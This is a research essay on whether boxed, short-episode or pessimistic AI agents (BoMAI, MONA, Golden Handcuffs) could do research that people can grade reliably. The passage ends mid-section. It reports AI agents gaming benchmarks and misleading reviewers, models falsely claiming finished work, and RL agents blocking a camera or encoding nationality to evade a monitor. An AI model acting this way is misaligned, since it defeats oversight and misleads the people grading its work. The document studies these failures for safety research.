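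AI systems produced a lot of research in 2026, and people graded it in very different ways. None of these systems was boxed or pessimistic, so their successes are weak evidence of how capable a restricted agent would be. They are better evidence about grading, because a mathematical proof or research paper is equally hard to judge whether or not the AI that wrote it was boxed.

### Proofs that a machine can check

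A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one. People and AI systems write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes the aim as "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture", which is what a boxed agent's operator needs.

The checker is an ordinary program, so it can run inside the sealed room. Before the episode, people write a theorem in Lean. The agent writes a proof and gets a reward of 1 if the proof passes the checker and 0 if it fails. Unlike Cohen's protein example, which needs a laboratory in the room, this needs only a computer.

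However, the checker only verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what people meant. If the statement accidentally contains two contradictory assumptions, a short proof can use the contradiction to establish any conclusion. An agent that maximises reward would look for such mistakes, so people have to write and check the statement themselves before the episode. If the agent translates an informal question into Lean, the operator has to judge whether the translation is faithful.

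On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most of the results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

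OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, the procedure was a lot like a boxed episode, in which an agent receives a question and returns a text. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the claim as unverified until others could run the model.

According to the repository's own figure, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. People had to judge the other results by reading the arguments.

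Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worried most about the proofs without Lean verification.

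The manuscripts were slow and often unpleasant to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one was formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

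Some of those unreadable papers may be correct, and a human judge who rejected them could make the opposite mistake from the one Christiano feared. An operator who rewarded clear writing would teach the agent to avoid true results that are hard to explain, as well as to offer false ones that read well. A proof checker makes neither mistake. It also saves time, since one expert who refereed a paper a week would need about eight years to get through 400.

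Even specialists' confidence in a result is a poor substitute for checking it. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. After experts commented, OpenAI said that at least five attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

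Later events suggest that much more of mathematics will become checkable. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and by November it said the same job took 30 hours. Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. The company reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Quanta Magazine reported that independent experts were satisfied with both companies' work. But automatic translation can still fail. Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors, and Lee points to problems with the formal version of OpenAI's claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem.

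A checker establishes that a theorem is true, but people still have to judge whether it is new or important. Scientific American reported that the key step in an earlier OpenAI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which made the result less original than it first seemed. Experts who knew the literature had to point this out. This limitation is tolerable for a boxed agent, because people can choose important problems before the episode begins.

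None of this makes it likely that BoMAI itself could find such proofs. OpenAI's model was an unrestricted system backed by a developer's full resources. But if a practical boxed agent had similar mathematical ability, its operator could reward it correctly without understanding its proofs.

### Alignment failures with a benchmark

Some alignment research can also be scored automatically, although a score is a weaker guarantee than a proof. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that make language models behave better. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, which are fixed tests with scoring rules.

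The failures were deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training program and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator then tested the model and returned a score. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving.

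On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained model's result − original result) / (1 − original result)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 gets a score of 0.5 because it closed half the gap to a perfect result of 1. The evaluator combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the corresponding root. If a method scores 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, its ordinary average is 0.4 but its geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving only on the easy benchmarks.

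The agents succeeded by this measure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. It also held for almost every failure when tested with Petri, an automated audit that uses longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

### Could the agents game the score?

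Chen and colleagues expected cheating and built several defences against it. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitoring model read each training program before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the trained model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

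The researchers later confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts did more than one). Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

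Even in an honest search, the best score is partly luck. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error of about 2 points, the best score will be about 5 points too high. The unseen benchmark and the Petri audits are valuable because a method that was only lucky on the first tests should lose its advantage on new ones.

It is much less clear whether these defences would hold against an ideal reward maximiser. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. BoMAI would cheat whenever cheating had the higher expected reward, and its safety theorem wouldn't prevent this, because the theorem covers only power outside the room. An agent that seeks no outside power, and so counts as unambitious, could still ruin the research by corrupting an evaluator inside the room. BoMAI's designers would have to keep the evaluator out of its reach, as the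 study did, and expect much more determined attempts to get to it.

In other ways the work would suit a sealed room, since the processor, the benchmarks and a copy of the literature could all go inside. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they cut off internet access, but removing the prepared literature survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so these results are only suggestive. Each attempt also began in a fresh session with a file of notes from earlier attempts, which is fairly close to BoMAI's short episodes and long memory. However, the agents needed to run programs, and BoMAI as defined only displays text to its operator.

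### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. After the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours, their best method beat the best human one on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

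The comparison favoured the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. There were only about four human ideas for each failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents needed only one method that did both to win. The study is good evidence that agents can search cheaply when they have a score to guide them (about $4 an hour for each agent, against $150 for a researcher), but not that their judgement is better than a researcher's.

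In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early Opus model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is closer to the job people would want a restricted agent to do, since a weaker system was helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet was now optimising for the audit itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

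All of these results depend on someone having already built a benchmark for the failure. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure may not have one, and that failures that appear only after days of work would give the agents much slower feedback. They expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability in those cases.

### Open questions that experts grade

Much research has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments.

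The agents did all the engineering without help. Their first ideas were close to those of the original authors, but the agents rejected these ideas based on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The original authors graded the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems recurred.

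Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The study's evidence about capability could also soon be out of date. The graders easily recognised bad work, which matters more for a boxed agent.

That is mildly encouraging, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The graders had spent months answering the same questions, whereas people usually want an agent to work on questions that nobody has answered yet. The papers were also unpersuasive. The graders gave them only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity and found it hard to tell what mattered in them, so the papers did little to test Christiano's worry about an agent that is very good at finding what will impress its judge.

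Other judges would be less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Such random disagreement would slow a boxed agent's learning without biasing it. A consistent weakness, such as a preference for confident conclusions, would be worse, because the agent could learn to exploit it in every episode.

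*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that alignment research is especially vulnerable to this kind of consistent mistake. Many of its tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so an automated programme could produce compelling work with a critical error that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that the next system was aligned when it wasn't. This could happen even if no agent was sabotaging the research, so a boxed agent with no interest in power outside its box could still give its developers a faulty design for an unrestricted successor.

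### Work that looks finished

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how current systems behave when their work is hard to check. They stop early and claim to have finished, play down problems, and sometimes cheat without clearly saying so. On conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, they barely seem to try. The author suspects the main cause is training that rewarded work for looking successful to a grader.

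BoMAI has the same incentive in a purer form, because its only reward is the operator's approval. The post is therefore some evidence for Christiano's side, but it rests mainly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks. The author also thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced on comparable work within a year, but that it would very likely persist where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one.

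The post also bears on Cohen's plan to have the agent criticise its own proposals. When the author asked a system whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so a simple follow-up question can evidently recover some of what the first answer left out. Using a separate copy of the system as a reviewer also helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer, occasionally even when its instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress.

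AI reviewers did better in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Over dozens of rounds of revision, they never recommended accepting the agents' papers, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A boxed agent would have more reason to respond well if the operator withheld reward until the objections were answered, but it would gain just as much from an answer that only seemed adequate.

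The reviewers' perfect record of rejecting bad papers is also weak evidence that they can recognize good research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Nobody tested them on a good paper. Conclusions about the human graders are limited in the same way, since the graders saw two weak papers and no strong ones.

### How persuasive an agent can be

An operator would find it harder to tell good research from convincing research if the agent argued better than any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of an online persuasion contest. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts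 chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still more persuasive after the experts had practised against the AI that beat them.

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, traced the AI's advantage to how much information it could produce and how fast. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

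A boxed agent's designers could impose the same limits, since everything it does passes through one screen, but this would make the agent less useful, as Dai had pointed out. The study also gives reason to doubt that a human critic in the room could balance an AI advocate. An opponent of equal ability, as in AI safety via debate, looks more promising, provided being right gives a debater a real advantage.

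The experiments measured persuasion, and an AI can persuade people of true things. They also tested conversations about issues, whereas a boxed agent's operator would be a specialist who knows that the agent pursues a high reward and who can stop and think. The study therefore makes it less plausible that an ordinary operator could resist a very capable agent, but it doesn't establish how often such an agent would mislead an expert about a technical claim.

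### Which research falls on which side

The table lists kinds of research from easiest to hardest to check. For a boxed agent, what matters is whether the operator can grade the work reliably before the door opens.

| Kind of research | What can set the reward in the room | How bad work could still earn reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem that people have stated formally | A proof checker | The statement isn't what people meant |
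| Reducing a known failure in a language model | Benchmarks and automated audits | Luck, imitation of the test, or harm that no test measures |
| Designing a protein with a measurable property | A quick laboratory test | The property turns out not to matter in patients |
| Proposing a cancer treatment | An expert's opinion, because trials take months or years | The proposal is plausible and wrong |
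| Choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them | An expert's opinion | Weak evidence reads like a finding |
| Arguing that a new kind of AI system is safe | An expert's opinion | Nobody notices the error |

A single project usually contains work from several rows. For example, a boxed agent could prove theorems like those about BoMAI, and a checker could confirm the proofs. But the checker couldn't confirm that the Space Requirements Assumption, on which BoMAI's safety depends, holds in a real room. In alignment research, a restricted agent could therefore supply proofs and training methods that people can trust fairly well, but people would still have to decide whether these add up to a safe system. The evidence supports the idea that such an agent could be a useful assistant for work in the first two rows, but gives much less support to Cohen's hope of asking a boxed agent how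 to build a safe unrestricted one.

For the lower rows, Cohen and Dai disagreed about whether practice makes an operator harder to fool, and an experiment could test this. Mathematics would be a good place to start, because the proof checker Lean can supply the right answers. Researchers would collect claims that Lean has proved and similar claims that it has disproved. An agent would write an informal argument for every claim, including the false ones, and expert judges would reward the arguments before learning which claims are true.

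The researchers would then test more persuasive arguments. Depending on the condition, a judge would see the agent's first argument, the most convincing of ten, or the most convincing of 100. A second model, trained to predict the judges' approval, would make the selection. Some judges would work alone, some would get a criticism from a fresh copy of the agent, and some would watch two agents debate. About 80 arguments in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish judges who are right 60% of the time from those who are right 80% of the time. The results would give Cohen's method real support if the judges remained accurate even when shown the most convincing of 100 arguments, and improved as they learned from their mistakes. If their accuracy fell towards 50% as the arguments became more appealing, Christiano's objection would apply even to experts in a field with unusually clear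 standards.

Success in mathematics wouldn't show that operators can judge alignment research, where experts agree less about what counts as a good argument. Kirgis and colleagues' method could extend the test to that field. Researchers would take unpublished papers whose authors know how the experiments came out, have agents argue for both the true conclusions and false ones, and ask experts outside the original team to grade the arguments. Each paper would take days of expert time, but the test would include the good work that the 2026 study lacked, and its agents would be trying to win the grader's approval.

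## What sealing and short episodes cost

Even an operator who judged research perfectly would get less from a boxed episodic agent than from an unrestricted one. The room cuts the agent off from live tools, data and experiments, and the short episodes give it no reason to prepare for later ones. When the agent needs something from outside, a person has to bring it into the room, which takes time. An operator also usually has to sit with the agent while it runs. The size of each drawback depends heavily on the kind of work, and designers can reduce some of them.

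### Working without live access

In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of 1,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A boxed agent might have written similar fixes from a copy of the code, but it couldn't have checked whether the errors became rarer. People would have had to install the fixes, record what happened and give the agent the results.

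Typing is slow for anything longer than a short report. At an assumed 40 words a minute, a person would need about 700 hours to enter 10 megabytes of text. Designers could instead copy data onto the computer between episodes, when the door is open. This wouldn't let any information out during an episode, but BoMAI's design doesn't include such an input, so somebody would have to check BoMAI's safety argument again.

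The sealed room can also contain equipment. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses about an AI safety problem, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of a performance gap in about 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the task had a score to guide the agents. But the experiments apparently needed only computers, so the whole project could probably have run in a sealed room with enough processors.

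Patients, markets and the users of a live service can't go into the room, so an agent doing research on them has to work from old data and wait for people to bring new results. Isolation has become more valuable, though, because some developers' agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026.

### Carrying results through the door

The delay matters most when experiments are quick. Chen and colleagues' agents trained a small model for about 30 minutes in each attempt, so 50 attempts in a row would take 25 hours. Suppose the processor were outside the room, and a person needed another two hours per attempt to leave, set up the experiment and return. They could complete three attempts in an eight-hour day, so all 50 would take 17 working days.

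The same two hours would hardly matter for a laboratory test that takes two months. Quick experiments on a computer are also the easiest to move into the room, so good design could avoid much of this delay. The delay matters most for experiments that give results within minutes but need the outside world, such as testing a change on a website's users.

### Rewarding preparation before it pays off

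Better equipment doesn't give an episodic agent a reason to prepare for later work, for example by cleaning a dataset it will need next week. The operator can give it one by rewarding the cleaning itself, based on how useful it looks.

The nearest practical test of this idea comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the reward that follows it. MONA trains each action only on

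immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can therefore learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets undeserved reward through several steps, none of which would have been enough alone. It doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small environments and published the work at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

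In one MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that ordinary reinforcement learning often led the agent to write tests that covered only an easy case. If the problem was to count the items in a list, the agent might test only an empty list and then write code that always returns zero. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its code did better on good tests it hadn't seen.

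Filan asked why MONA's agent didn't also write easy tests, since they would be just as correct. Lindner thought the grading model probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, and said the team hadn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. So the result depended partly on the overseer's judgment of what makes a good test. The team had also told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it much.

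In another environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The designers had made nationality predict the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor didn't notice. MONA's agent didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

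The monitor's penalty had little effect on this result. The team once reversed the penalty by accident, which rewarded the agents for mentioning nationality, and they behaved much the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence about short-sighted training but weak evidence about approval.

The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in a second box, and even a detour of 20 steps costs only 0.2 points. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the data that the DeepMind team released, without repeating the training:

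| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the intended task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The team also built an auction game in which two agents could collude. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent, and the team left the game out of its main results.

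### Where MONA loses performance

In these environments, most of the reward the agent lost was reward people didn't want it to have. The method reduces useful performance when a good plan is hard to recognise from its early steps.

Suppose approval for a step equals the score an expert would get by finishing the project from there. The expert would score 5 after the usual next step and 7 after an unusual one. MONA's agent takes the unusual step and does better than the expert would have. Now suppose a different unusual step could lead to a score of 10, but only if followed by a second unusual step that the expert wouldn't think of. The expert would score only 3 after the first step, so approval for that step is 3 and the agent never takes it.

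Farquhar and colleagues prove that with this kind of approval, the agent gets at least as much reward as the expert from any starting point. If approval were based on the best possible policy instead, the agent would be optimal, but it is hard to imagine an overseer who could give such approval for open research. Their example of what MONA might miss is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained the agent not to play it.

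Errors in the approval also reduce performance. When the team added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. It could still do the task well without cheating, but with a long enough planning horizon it learned to block the camera.

The overseer can't avoid these errors by waiting to see what each step leads to. In a version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the approval the agent received depended on how that decision turned out. The agent again learned to hide the nationality, this time so that the copy would use it. Approval therefore has to be based on a prediction. This is a serious limitation in research, where the best evidence that a step was useful is often its result. People can still use past results to make better predictions.

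Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that people who reward an AI based on their predictions can end up rewarding bad long-term plans. In his example, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. A person imagines the rest, expects it to sell well and approves, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda. An operator who rewards preparation therefore faces the same difficulty of judging research described in the previous section.

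Heath replaced ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned version. One simple statistical model estimated whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated whether it belonged to the cheating. Approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

Heath's experiment can't show how much of this apparently enormous loss came from imperfect approval and how much from too little training. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails at almost everything also has few chances to cheat. Longer runs with the same learned approval would be a useful, inexpensive next test.

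### How far this applies to BoMAI

MONA has no sealed room, so its experiments don't measure the effects of lost access, delay or operators. Its agent is also more short-sighted than BoMAI. The basic version optimises one action at a time, such as one reply, whereas BoMAI plans across a whole episode.

BoMAI's safety theorem is about power outside the room, while MONA's theorem shows that its training objective gives the agent no incentive to influence states and rewards after the current step. MONA's theorem doesn't establish how a trained network will behave, and Farquhar and colleagues state that a MONA agent could still take the first step of a reward hack by luck.

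MONA shows that short-sighted training and a sensible overseer can produce useful work over two steps in language tasks, and over somewhat longer sequences in a toy world. Nobody has measured how much it reduces performance on a research project lasting weeks. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. They expected it to become worthwhile once people could no longer rely on spotting an agent's bad behaviour.

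### How much work fits into an episode

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours in 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the strongest models' true time horizons are unknown.

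Agents often work faster than people, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may not need a 16-hour episode. If it worked four times as fast (an assumed figure), it would finish a 16-hour task in four hours, which an operator could sit through. A month of human work, or about 160 hours, would take the agent 40 hours. No operator could stay that long, and letting in a replacement would mean opening the door, which ends the episode. So as horizons grow, more of what unrestricted agents can do alone will take longer than an operator's shift. Checkable tasks could have much longer episodes, because a program can give the reward instead of an operator.

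Most current use is far from this limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before a person stepped in or it stopped, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from just under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. Many people evidently already work with agents in short turns, though one project may take hundreds of turns.

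A longer project can also be split into episodes. This works best if a reviewer can grade each part separately and the agent can resume from written notes. A large formal proof divides into smaller theorems. Software divides into components with their own tests, and an episodic agent that writes the tests has no incentive to make them easy for a later episode. A search for better training methods divides into separately scored attempts.

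Exploratory projects are harder to split into short episodes. A researcher may spend weeks on measurements that look pointless until an unexpected pattern appears, and no reviewer could have known in advance which week's work deserved a high reward. Repairing a live system is also hard to split, because each action depends on how the system responded to the last one.

Reviews can improve a project as well as slow it down. Suppose a project has ten parts, each with a 90% chance of being right. If an agent works straight through and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds only 35% of the time. If it instead does one part per episode, and a reviewer catches every mistake and has the agent redo that part, the project always succeeds and takes about 11 episodes on average. A less reliable reviewer would help less, and an unrestricted agent could also have its work reviewed this way.

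### Operator hours per useful result

The operator's time depends on how many episodes a project needs and how often their output is good enough:

operator hours per result = accepted episodes needed × operator hours per episode ÷ share of episodes accepted

All the figures in this table are assumptions. Each project needs ten accepted one-hour episodes. An operator who stays in the room spends another hour entering, reviewing the work and leaving.

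| Arrangement | Operator hours per episode | Share accepted | Operator hours per result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An expert stays in the room | 2 | 50% | 40 |
| An expert stays, and the task is harder | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| A program gives the reward, and a person starts the episode and collects the work | 0.25 | 50% | 5 |

Spending forty hours on a result is worthwhile if the expert would otherwise need six months to get it, but pointless if the expert would need only a week. The boxed agent is most useful when judging an answer takes much less time than finding it. The table doesn't include the mentor's hours, which would add to the total.

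Anthropic's nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours at about $22.50 an hour, or about $18,000 in total. If each had worked in its own room with an operator, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used for a researcher, the operators would have added $120,000. The total would then have been $138,000, nearly eight times the original cost, which is an alignment tax of about 670%. Leike thought that a tax of ten times or more could be acceptable for alignment research. Putting all nine agents in one room with one operator would have added only about $13,000, but BoMAI's proof covers a single agent, and several agents in one room might affect each other's rewards.

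Unrestricted agents also need human help. More than half of OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour agent tasks required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If each task takes six hours and half the tasks need one 30-minute intervention, an unrestricted agent uses an average of 15 minutes of human time per task. A boxed agent would use 24 times as much, because its operator would spend all six hours in the sealed room. The gap would be considerably smaller for tasks that need several long interventions.

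Staffing becomes unrealistic at a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 of its agents were running at once. Keeping one operator with each agent around the clock would take about 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. If a program gave the rewards and each day-long episode needed 15 minutes of a person's time, about 1,300 people would be enough.

A developer that wanted boxed agents only for alignment research might need far fewer. Running 100 of them around the clock, each with its own operator, would take 420 people. A large company could afford that, but it might have trouble finding that many people who can judge alignment research.

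## What caution and asking for help cost

A pessimistic agent doesn't need an operator beside it, but its caution can limit its usefulness for research. Researchers look for new results, while a pessimistic agent avoids causing anything that has never happened before. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) acknowledge in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that these aims can conflict. If an outcome requires superhuman performance that none of the mentors can reach, then achieving it would be unprecedented, so the agent won't cause it.

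Cohen and Hutter concluded that pessimism doesn't seriously impair an agent, because the agent still earns at least as much reward as its mentor. That is good enough for running a power station, where people mostly want the performance of a competent person, but it is little help with a problem that no available mentor has solved.

### Which discoveries the penalty blocks

Under Corollary 6, the penalty L that makes the Golden Handcuffs agent leave an event to its mentors doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the event is harmful, so it is the same for a disaster and a cure that each take 50 bits to describe.

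Suppose no mentor has ever earned a reward above 0.7, and a research agent could either earn more than 0.75 or produce a valid formal proof of a particular conjecture, each for the first time. A program can detect the high reward by comparing the latest reward with 0.75, so assume it needs 50 bits. A program that detects the proof must contain a proof checker and the statement of the conjecture, so assume it needs 20,000 bits. These figures leave out the corollary's unknown constant, which raises both thresholds by the same factor. An L of 2^60, or about 10^18, is then a thousand times the threshold for the high reward, but falls short of the threshold for the proof by a factor of about 10^6,000.

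Corollary 6 strictly covers only events that the agent's own action completes, and a reward arrives after the action. But under the theorem behind the corollary, the agent hands over to a mentor as soon as the high reward has occurred, because from then on it expects a value of −1 or less. The agent takes this into account when planning. With γ = 0.99, a plan that it thinks has a 50% chance of earning the high reward at the next step is worth at most about 0.01, so it would choose a routine plan worth 0.6 instead.

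The agent may avoid the proof too, because one moment can fit many descriptions and the shortest one matters most. Suppose a proof checker sets the reward, and no one has yet earned more than 0.5, the partial credit for lemmas. A complete proof would earn 1. The moment when the agent proves the conjecture then has a short description, "the first reward above one half", and that alone would make the agent avoid the proof.

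Designers could get around this by having the mentors prove easy theorems until they have earned a few dozen full rewards. At this L, the simple description "a reward of 1" would then no longer stop the agent. Some other short description still might, because the corollary gives conditions under which the agent must hold back but none that guarantee it will go ahead. Caution should still be less of an obstacle when a discovery looks like routine work from the outside. The agent is more likely to prove a hard theorem after many easy ones than to build the first working example of a new kind of machine.

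The rule also has odd effects on an agent that improves in small steps. The agent might raise its best reward from 0.76 to 0.77 alone, but it might have to wait for a mentor before going from 0.74 to 0.76, because that step crosses an especially simple number, three quarters.

Harmful events with long descriptions also escape the restriction. An L low enough to allow a 20,000-bit proof also allows a 20,000-bit attack on a particular bank's software, and raising L to rule out the attack would rule out the proof. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that some other designs combine optimism about opportunities with pessimism about dangers, but that telling the two apart in an unknown environment takes additional assumptions. Choosing a better L therefore can't solve the problem, and somebody has to tell the agent which kinds of novelty are harmless.

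### Bolder mentors

To remedy this, Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. Once a mentor has caused an event often enough, the agent can cause it too, and may then go much further than the mentor did. A Golden Handcuffs mentor only has to know some safe action to take, whereas the human overseer in an older scheme by Saunders and colleagues had to recognise catastrophic actions and block them.

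This works well if an easy example is enough to make a whole class of events familiar, as with the theorems, but badly if the achievement itself is the new event, because a mentor must then achieve it first. That mentor would already have to be superhuman, and a developer who could build and verify one would have much less need for the agent.

If the mentors are short programs and L is large enough, the Golden Handcuffs agent, much like the 2020 agent, never takes an action that no mentor would take. Short programs with strict limits will probably be the easiest mentors for people to verify, but they are also the mentors whose limits the agent would be least likely to exceed.

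How much this matters depends on what counts as an action. If each action is one typed character, and the mentor has some chance of typing any character, the rule excludes nothing, so the agent can still write a page that no mentor would have written. But if each action is a complete laboratory procedure, and the mentors choose only from an approved list, the agent can never use a procedure that isn't on the list.

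The most promising bold mentor is probably a program that searches for proofs and whose only output is text sent to a proof checker. Verifying that it is safe mostly means verifying that it has no other outputs. A mentor that runs real experiments is much harder to verify, because a proof of its safety has to cover what the experiments might do.

### What agents that ask for help can guarantee

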